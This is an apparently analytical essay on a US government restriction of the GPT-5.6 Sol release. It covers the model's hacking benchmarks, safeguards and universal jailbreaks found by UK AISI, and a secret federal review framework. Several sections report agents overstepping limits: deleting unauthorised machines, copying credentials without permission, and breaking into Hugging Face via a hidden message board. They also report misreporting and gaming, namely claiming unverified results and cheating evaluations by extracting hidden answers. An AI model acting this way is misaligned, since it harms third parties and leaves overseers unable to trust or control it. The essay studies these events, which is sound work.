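GPT-5.6 Sol was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, though probably not by a wide margin, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public. The best reason to delay Sol was that its safeguards could be bypassed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, got past them in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI left that finding out of its 26 June safety report and published it on 9 July, the day it released Sol to everyone.

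Whether Sol deserved special treatment depends on how much harm it could do without safeguards and how hard those safeguards were to bypass.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates its models under the Preparedness Framework, its own policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report it published at the start of the preview, describes the two relevant levels of cyber capability.

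A model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at a larger scale. It could do that by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose owners have taken some care to secure them. It could also do it by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a system through a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

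OpenAI rated Sol High but not Critical, the same rating it had given GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which it had already released. It also rated Terra and Luna High, the first time it had given smaller members of a model family that rating in any category.

The gap between the two levels is wide. A model could help criminals break into thousands of badly defended networks without coming close to Critical, which is defined in terms of hardened systems. So officials could be right to worry about Sol even if OpenAI was right that it wasn't Critical.

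### OpenAI's own tests

To check for High capability, OpenAI chose 63 hacking puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. In each one, the model has to break into a program or machine and retrieve a hidden string. Sol scored 96.7%, which is too close to the maximum to show how far its abilities extend. The GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier ones on CVE-Bench, where models have to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code.

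OpenAI relied mainly on a harder test, VulnLMP, to rule out Critical capability. In this test, OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended software and let it investigate for days at a time. The targets included web browsers, and OpenAI's launch announcement named Chromium (the open-source basis of Google Chrome) and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. With at least one flaw, it got further than GPT-5.5, which could only use the flaw to crash the program.

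OpenAI blamed Sol's failure more on poor judgement than on a lack of ideas. Sol was bad at deciding which leads to pursue further and at turning a crash into something an attacker could use. The failure is good evidence that Sol couldn't complete such an attack alone under the test conditions, but weaker evidence about how much it could help an expert, who could supply the missing judgement. OpenAI also acknowledged that its evaluations give a lower bound on Sol's ability, since longer runs or different tools might reveal more.

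Two other tests had no threshold. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed code, a short description of the bug and the fix, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. Graders check for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, and give credit for partial progress. OpenAI reported that Sol was "competitive with Mythos Preview" while producing about a third as much output.

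That result, which came from OpenAI, supports the administration's description of Sol as "Mythos-like". But ExploitBench covers one piece of software and gives the model the flaw's location, so the result doesn't show that Sol matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws or at moving through a defended network.

ExploitGym, which researchers at UC Berkeley created with OpenAI and other labs, is broader and stricter. It has 869 challenges based on known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. In each challenge, the model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. Partial progress earns no credit. The score depends on how much work the model does, so OpenAI published the results as curves. Sol scored highest of OpenAI's models for a given amount of output, and all three GPT-5.6 models improved when they reasoned for longer.

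### What outside testers found

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran three sets of challenges in cooperation with OpenAI. In the newest, FrontierCyber, the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, nobody plants a flaw in advance or tells the model where to look. UK AISI tested the model on expert-level puzzles and simulated company networks. OpenAI summarised Irregular's and UK AISI's results in the final version of its safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

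| Test | What the model had to do | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in real products | 19 of 197 | 11 of 205 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack scenarios | 28% on average | About 25% |
| Expert puzzles (UK AISI) | Solve expert-level hacking challenges | 95% | 85% |
| The Last Ones (UK AISI) | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 7 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
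| Doing Life (UK AISI) | Reach step 21 of 23 on a network with more defences | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |

Sol did better on every line, but the samples are small. If the two models were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of at least that size would appear by chance about 7% of the time. In Irregular's third set, both models solved all 22 challenges at least once and had similar success rates. Irregular judged Sol on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, while UK AISI called it stronger.

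In Irregular's tests, Sol also found high-impact zero-days in widely used systems, including one that let users with read-only access to a database change and delete its data. These discoveries are more worrying than a test score, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones. Anyone who thinks they justified restricting Sol therefore has to explain why GPT-5.5 could stay on sale.

UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access to the network and someone had told it to attack. A small hospital or a town council might well have such a network. The institute cautioned that its simulations were smaller and simpler than real networks.

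CAISI's tests would be the most relevant to the government's decision, but OpenAI included none of their results in the system card's section on outside cyber tests. If the administration gave the wider release a green light after those tests, as Axios' source claimed, CAISI probably found nothing that officials thought justified holding the model back any longer. That wouldn't show whether they were right to hold it back in June.

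The reported reasons for the restriction were all about cybersecurity, but OpenAI also rated Sol High for biological and chemical risk. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol with its biological content filters off and concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. In OpenAI's tests, Sol's trained refusals of severe biological requests were slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5's (94.3% against 95.8%).

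### The safeguards

OpenAI trained Sol to refuse prohibited requests, such as for help with malware, even when users disguise them. Automated classifiers check conversations as they happen. A fast one looks for dangerous topics and passes anything suspicious to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. For higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. Repeated suspicious behaviour can lead to a review of the user's account and sometimes a ban.

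OpenAI reported that with these measures in place, Sol completed only 1.5% of a set of sensitive cyber requests, compared with 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security specialists. This slightly weakens OpenAI's complaint about cyber defenders, because even after the general release, a defender using ordinary Sol could not get help with most requests of this kind, but the model would still review code and help write patches.

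The examples OpenAI published from that test are direct requests, but a serious attacker would try a jailbreak. OpenAI was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. It reasoned that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new trick for each one, rather than a single universal jailbreak, would soon find the work too slow and expensive.

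OpenAI therefore spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 time, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would take about 80 years to do that much work. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak they found let the model solve 83.0% of tasks on a hacking benchmark, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% at first, and OpenAI reduced this to zero by strengthening the safeguards. The zero result applies only to that jailbreak.

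Four private testing companies also looked for universal jailbreaks from 3 June. OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

UK AISI's results were much less reassuring. Its testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, including some that let Sol carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce Sol's hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

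The testers had advantages that real attackers lack. They could read the wording of OpenAI's policies, follow the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, and see at once whether a classifier had flagged them. A criminal would probably need much longer than a few hours. Still, OpenAI's argument about safeguards depends on universal jailbreaks being hard to find, and this was the best independent test of that.

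The findings also make the government's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic look odd. Going by the public descriptions, UK AISI's jailbreaks of Sol allowed more than the Fable jailbreak that led Commerce to impose export controls on Anthropic. One difference is that UK AISI reported its jailbreaks privately, and OpenAI could work on them before the general release.

OpenAI also tested its classifiers on a deliberately difficult test set, where they flagged 80.6% of the dangerous cyber conversations. An attacker who needed hundreds of exchanges would have trouble getting them all past the classifiers, unless a jailbreak worked on every one.

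### Unrequested actions and fabricated results

Officials worried about people misusing Sol, but OpenAI also found that it sometimes did things its users had not asked for. To measure this, the company had Sol and GPT-5.5 each continue from the beginnings of its own staff's coding sessions. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or turning off monitoring.

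Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI said the absolute rates were low. Level 4 is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, and OpenAI saw none of it from Sol. The company published summaries of three incidents from its internal use of the model:

- A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and shut down the work running on them.
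- Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it knew it had not.
- Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine to keep a job running, without the user's permission.

OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause, and advised people to supervise Sol on long coding tasks. In a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, however, OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented the work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did.

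METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, could not measure Sol's abilities properly because the model cheated so often. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The group detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR normally estimates the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours for Sol if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust.

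METR still believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on scores OpenAI had shared. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that a result from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, might complicate that. In 16% of Apollo's samples, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or just mentioned them less often.

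All of this is a better argument for supervising Sol closely wherever it runs, including inside OpenAI, than for limiting it to 20 customers. The argument for the limit is weak because those customers faced the same risk of losing their files.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 26 June, the day the preview began, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations took control of a server that supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, staff traced the activity to the evaluation and saw the agents using the server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI removed the agents' access, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

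Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that this was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May.

On 8 July, a day before Sol's general release, agents working on ExploitGym challenges got onto the internet again. Over the following days they used login credentials they found exposed online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into parts of the platform, and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

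At OpenAI's offices, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

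In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the other model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. By August it was clear that the prototype had done most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to Sol, and the technical report adds that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

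Sol played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out, ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get more sensitive information. A second Sol agent copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset, and a third read ten protected rows of evaluation data.

All of these agents ran without the public version's safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities. The incident therefore shows that Sol without safeguards could carry out a known attack on a live commercial system. It doesn't show that Sol could have devised the attack, or that a member of the public could have got Sol to do the same.

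The Hugging Face incident weakens one reason for discounting the earlier tests, that simulated networks are easier than real ones. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to this level of ability. If so, the bigger surprise was that the models used it on a real company without anyone telling them to.

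The incident also exposed a possible gap in the tests OpenAI used to place Sol below Critical. Together, the agents reached milestones that the investigators thought similar agents would probably not have reached alone. A test of one agent, or of one organised team, could miss what a large group might do by sharing discoveries. The prototype's intrusion looks much like the attacks in the Critical definition, though it is debatable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. OpenAI said it would review the incident under the Preparedness Framework when its investigation was complete.

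### What the break-in says about vetting releases

Limiting Sol's customers could not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved. A government test of Sol before its release would not have covered the prototype either. The June order ties the government's review period to a planned release, and no release of the prototype was planned. The incident therefore supports government vetting of releases only if that vetting would also reach a company's private experiments.

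A better case for government involvement is that testers had already seen similar behaviour on a small scale. OpenAI's 26 June report described Sol using credentials without permission. UK AISI also saw Sol respond to an impossible task by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute. An agency with the power to inspect labs could have asked what OpenAI was doing to contain agents that behaved like this. CAISI was testing Sol during the same two weeks, but OpenAI's incident leaders had not yet understood what the message board meant, so they could hardly have warned anyone.

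OpenAI argued that its public safeguards would have made a large difference. In a test it designed afterwards, agents tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also found that its monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results suggest that the public version of Sol was much less likely to attack someone on its own, but they provide little evidence about the risk from people who set out to misuse it.

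The problem continued after the prototype. According to OpenAI, models went beyond the limits of the test 19 times in a UK AISI evaluation that began on 25 July. Two of those events involved Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models.

OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol be monitored in all training and evaluations that give them tools. In August it said that its next generation, Astra, "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Sol may therefore have been one of the last models for which OpenAI could rule out Critical with some confidence.

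### Who had the better case

The administration had good grounds for a short delay, because UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks and a jailbroken Sol could probably help someone attack a weakly defended network. OpenAI also had good reason to think that Sol was not a new kind of danger, since Sol never completed a browser exploit and outside testers measured modest gains over a model that was already public. The evidence for a delay seems somewhat stronger to me, because OpenAI's confidence in a public launch depended on its safeguards, which did worst in the most demanding independent test.

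A fairly simple experiment could settle most of the disagreement. Two similar groups of moderately skilled attackers would spend several weeks attacking realistic copies of hospital and company networks, one group using GPT-5.5 and the other using the public version of Sol with every safeguard on. The Sol group would have no inside knowledge of those safeguards. If it broke into many more networks, officials were right to treat the model differently. If the two groups did about equally well, restricting Sol while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale protected very few people.

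Real attacks after 9 July could also provide evidence, but only if investigators could show that the attacker used the public version of Sol and could not have done the same with an older model. They would also need to record which public version the attacker used, because on 6 August OpenAI put an updated Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, and results for one may not apply to the other.

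CAISI may already have run something like this experiment in late June and early July. If it published even a summary of how Sol compared with GPT-5.5, outsiders would have better evidence of whether the delay was justified than anything OpenAI or the White House has said.

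## What the two-week restriction cost and achieved

The restriction probably did little damage, because it lasted only thirteen days and nearly everyone it shut out could keep using GPT-5.5. It also gave OpenAI time to repair some weaknesses in Sol's safeguards before the public got the model. The public record doesn't show whether the US government prompted any of those repairs, or whether the repairs prevented any attacks.

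### Who had access and who did not

Between 26 June and 9 July, ordinary users could not get any of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's customer help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, explained that ChatGPT did not include them, even for paying subscribers, and that there was no waiting list. OpenAI invited organisations directly, and only those with an OpenAI account representative were eligible. That probably excluded most independent developers and small firms.

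The restriction also excluded most security teams. Through its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI verifies security professionals and then relaxes some safeguards for them. Members got no access to the preview unless OpenAI separately invited their organisation. This is hard to reconcile with the administration's aim of putting defenders first, since OpenAI had already vetted these people. It is unclear whether the company proposed admitting them as a group.

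OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 organisations that received access. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock service, while OpenAI's announcement mentioned only its own programming interface and Codex. *GPT 5.6 release*, a post in ndurner's personal newsletter, names three people who supposedly had early access: Ethan Mollick, Derya Unutmaz and Peter Gostev. Mollick is a business-school professor and Unutmaz an immunologist, so neither is an obvious choice for defending computer networks. But OpenAI did not admit individuals to the preview, and the three may have used an earlier test version or gained access through an organisation.

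OpenAI expanded the preview worldwide on 7 July, so some foreign partners may have waited eleven days instead of thirteen. It is unclear how many customers it added before then.

### What defenders lost

Defenders outside the preview still had GPT-5.5, and those OpenAI had approved could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to AI Law Wiki, that tool can test a network by attacking it, find and exploit flaws, and reverse-engineer malware. In Irregular's tests, Sol found somewhat more flaws in real products than GPT-5.5 did, so a team without it may have missed a few. But OpenAI gave no example in its June announcement of a flaw that a defender needed Sol to find.

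Even after the government's restriction ended, safeguards on the public version of Sol kept defenders from using its full abilities for some of their work. Members of Trusted Access for Cyber got looser safeguards with the general release, but OpenAI did not introduce GPT-5.6-Cyber, its version for security specialists, until August. OpenAI had good reason to be careful with that model, but the specialists with the most to gain waited longer for it than the government had made anyone wait for Sol.

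OpenAI's best reason for urgency, given in its July safety report, was that defenders' opportunity to fix flaws before attackers exploit them "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve". If so, a week's access now would help a defender more than a week next year. But two weeks is still a short delay when, as Cairncross said, organisations have neglected many of these problems for decades.

### Ball's argument about time at the frontier

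Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired, made a broader economic case against delay in his June essay. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the passage. A developer pays to train a model before it can sell it. In the first few months after release, few rivals can match the model, so the developer can charge well above what it costs to run. Then competitors catch up and margins shrink. The developer therefore has to recover much of the training cost in those first months, and a delay uses up some of them.

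As a rough illustration, suppose Sol had three months, or 91 days, before rivals overtook it, and would have earned the same margin each day. The 13 days of restriction would then have cost OpenAI about 14% of that margin. The three months is an assumption and does not come from Ball or OpenAI. With a six-month lead, the loss would be about 7%.

OpenAI probably lost less than the example suggests. It could earn revenue from the preview, since it had priced Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some customers outside the preview waited until after 9 July to spend the money. Others kept using GPT-5.5, which, according to ndurner, cost the same per token as Sol. ChatGPT subscribers kept paying their monthly fees. OpenAI therefore lost mainly the extra business that Sol would have attracted.

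The example could understate the loss if customers switched to a rival and stayed. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, eight days before Sol's general release. In its July launch post, which Tabbit reposted, OpenAI put Sol within one point of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of AI ability. Sol completed the tasks 61% faster and at roughly half the estimated cost. So for eight days, most customers who wanted a model of that quality could buy Anthropic's but not OpenAI's cheaper one. But Fable 5 had itself been suspended for nearly three weeks, during which OpenAI didn't have to compete with it.

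If every leading lab had to wait thirteen days, each model would come out later but rivals would also overtake it later, so its time at the frontier would hardly change. Customers would still get every model thirteen days late. Ball's point about margins therefore matters most when officials delay one company's model but not its rival's.

Ball also argued that companies are building data centres to sell AI services to the whole world. He wrote that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve whichever 100 companies the government allowed. He is surely right about a permanent list, but thirteen days would not make a data centre unprofitable, and its owner could run older models on it in the meantime. The Sol restriction could discourage investment only if investors took it as a sign of longer or more frequent restrictions to come.

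### Whether the delay helped Chinese competitors

RANE, a risk-analysis firm, argued that the administration's limits on releases and exports threatened to slow American innovation and could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad.

The restriction probably had little effect on development, because OpenAI's researchers could keep using Sol and training its successor while the public waited. It may even have held back Chinese labs a little, because they couldn't train their own models on Sol's answers until they had access to it.

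How much a delay matters also depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead is about nine months, as Mowshowitz estimates, thirteen days is about 5% of it. The loss is temporary, because the lead returns to its former size once the delayed model comes out.

A three-month review of every American model would be far more serious than the two-week restriction. It would cut the US lead in commercially available models by about a third for as long as the reviews continued.

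RANE's point about foreign sales is more persuasive. The administration had just excluded foreign organisations from the Sol preview, so a bank in Singapore choosing a supplier has to consider whether it will get the next American model at all. A Chinese model with downloadable weights doesn't carry that risk, since the bank can keep its own copy. The harm to foreign sales could outlast the restriction, depending on what buyers conclude from it, but RANE did not identify a sale that OpenAI had lost.

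### What changed before the general release

The delay gave CAISI more time to test the models, with OpenAI's experts on hand in Washington, Axios reported. Federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, Altman said, according to Quartz. He seemed to accept the reason for this, saying that a company that wants broad access to powerful models has to be "confident in [its] safety claims".

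The review may have covered more than cybersecurity. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) also lists biology and coding as strengths that drew federal scrutiny.

Altman did not describe the "many changes" that OpenAI made. The closest thing to a later account is the July version of OpenAI's safety report, which outsiders can compare with the June version. The safeguard scores are nearly the same in both.

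| Measure | 26 June report | 9 July report |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cyber conversations flagged, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Dangerous cyber prompts flagged | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Dangerous cyber answers flagged | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Dangerous biology conversations flagged, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Safe responses to severe biological requests | 94.3% | 94.3% |

Any improvement OpenAI made to its classifiers during the preview did not show up in its own tests of difficult cases. OpenAI may have changed something these tests don't measure, such as its rules for banning accounts.

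In the July report, OpenAI wrote that it was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The main findings in the June report include no similar claim. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, either because officials asked or because UK AISI kept getting past them. But it compared Sol with older models, so the safeguards in the 26 June version may have been just as strict.

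Some of the activity OpenAI counts as potentially harmful is legitimate work, so blocking more activity doesn't necessarily make a model safer. OpenAI acknowledged the inconvenience and gave ChatGPT and Codex users an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

OpenAI also added two measures to its description of Trusted Access for Cyber. Individual members would have to turn on stronger account security to keep using the models most capable at cyber work, and the company was taking further steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions". The second measure sounds like what American officials would ask for, given their worries about foreign access, but OpenAI did not say where the idea came from.

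In July, OpenAI was also more cautious in one passage about Sol's abilities. The June version said that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. The July version compares finding and fixing flaws with reliably carrying out complete attacks on "hardened targets" without human help. This wording allows for UK AISI's finding that Sol was good at attacking weakly defended networks. OpenAI kept the older wording elsewhere in the report.

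The best evidence that the restriction helped is the timing of the outside testing. The four private companies started looking for jailbreaks on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so they were still testing after the preview began. OpenAI says it dealt with their findings and worked on UK AISI's before the general release. If OpenAI had released Sol to everyone on 26 June, as Altman said it had planned, the public would probably have had the model before some of those fixes were finished.

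The delay helped here by giving these testers time. None of them worked for the US government, so the benefit didn't depend on officials in Washington contributing anything else. It may not have lasted long, because UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The administration had hoped for a different benefit, a head start for defenders. This could have mattered more than any change to the safeguards if the preview customers included makers of widely used software who used Sol to find and patch serious flaws before 9 July. No published figures show whether they did.

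### What disclosure would show a benefit

The public record supports the claim that testers and OpenAI's engineers had more time before the general release. It can't show that the government's review made Sol safer. OpenAI could show that by publishing a dated list of the changes it made, with who asked for each one and whether the company had already planned it. The list could leave out details that would help an attacker.

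UK AISI or CAISI could also try the same set of jailbreaks on the safeguards as they stood on 26 June and on 9 July, and publish the two success rates. A much lower rate on 9 July would show that Sol became harder to misuse during the delay. The list of changes would help show how much of that improvement came from the government's requests.

To measure the head start, OpenAI could report how many serious flaws its preview customers used Sol to find and patched before the general release, without naming the customers. Researchers could then give GPT-5.5 the same software and see how many of those flaws it found. If it found nearly all of them, the customers could have made nearly all the same repairs without early access to Sol.

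## Whether published rules have replaced case-by-case decisions

The administration wrote rules for reviewing AI models in the summer of 2026 but refused to publish them, and officials were apparently still approving early customers by email in mid-September. OpenAI may have got the repeatable process it asked for in June. It commented on a draft of the August framework and attended a meeting where officials presented the final version. The public can't check whether OpenAI got that process, because most public information about the rules comes from unnamed people at such meetings and from a lawsuit.

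### What the framework covers

The June order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the framework with AI developers. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the finished text with officials on 4 August.

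People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer can't be sure whether a model it is still training will count. It can ask, but the NSA's threshold is classified. "National security risks" also seems broader than the criterion in the June order, which based coverage on cyber capabilities alone. Read literally, the phrase would let officials cover a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

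The government's review lasts up to 30 days, during which the model must stay in a high-security environment with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of their use. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, a review would slow research as well as release, whereas the Sol restriction slowed only release. Officials from several offices take part, so they could still disagree about whose tests are enough, as they seem to have done in June.

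Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers then examine roughly what customers will get. But this approach leaves out research prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face attack, and testers will find any problems just when the company is ready to launch.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies they were considering extending it to these models. The exclusion is odd on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already copied. Officials may have reasoned that open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. They may also have wanted to avoid a fight with developers who publish their models.

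It is unclear who can qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments can. Conner had called the system de facto licensing in an earlier paper for the Center for American Progress. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in Sol before its general release, and a rule against sharing models abroad could have prevented those tests.

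### Why the administration kept it secret

The White House planned to give details of the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order required secrecy for the cyber benchmark but not for the framework. When reporters asked about this, an official replied that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no response. Officials had told AI companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

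Critics disagreed about whether the government should approve models, but they agreed that it should publish its rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," as Fortune (2026) reported. Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

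Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit the Sol release. Writing for the organisation, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without congressional oversight. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, and the California state senator Josh Becker filed declarations in support.

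In mid-September the government produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework was only "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

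The government refused on 30 October to release records on its AI testing framework, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and claimed it could not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal, which lists each record without disclosing its contents.

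The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government withheld it, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protected the document, and that it was privileged as part of the government's internal deliberations, legal advice or communications with the president.

These grounds look weaker for the framework than for the other records. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August the White House official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. The privilege for internal deliberations normally protects drafts and advice, not a policy that the government has adopted. The privilege for presidential communications can cover more, but it is harder to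 claim for a text that officials have gone through with several companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these points.

It is also hard to believe that all seven pages are too dangerous to release. The June order had already disclosed the 30-day limit and the subjects the framework was meant to cover, including confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property protection. A redacted version could at least have confirmed which of these subjects the final text covered.

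### How officials handled later models

The index is the best public evidence of what officials did after July. It lists the framework and 28 other records dated from 25 June to 17 September. Bot Mutiny says these 28 records, all emails except for one Commerce letter, told AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government wrote that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

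The index closely matches OpenAI's account of the Sol preview. Its first record dates from the day before the preview began and probably concerns GPT-5.6, though it could concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which returned to selected customers that week. Either way, the index supports Altman's statement that the government was approving customers and weakens the White House's July denial.

The label "covered model" is puzzling for June because the framework did not yet exist. Officials may have treated GPT-5.6 as covered before they had a finished test, or they may have applied the term later, when they compiled the index.

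The last record is dated almost seven weeks after the framework, so officials apparently went on clearing customers under the new rules. The records average about one every three days over the whole period, which suggests a routine, and in that sense the process is repeatable. But a company that submits a list and waits to hear which names officials have accepted still depends on a case-by-case decision, even if officials have a written procedure for making it.

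Customers couldn't see that procedure either. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but a bank that wanted early access could not consult any published criteria. The extent of the government's access was also unclear. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

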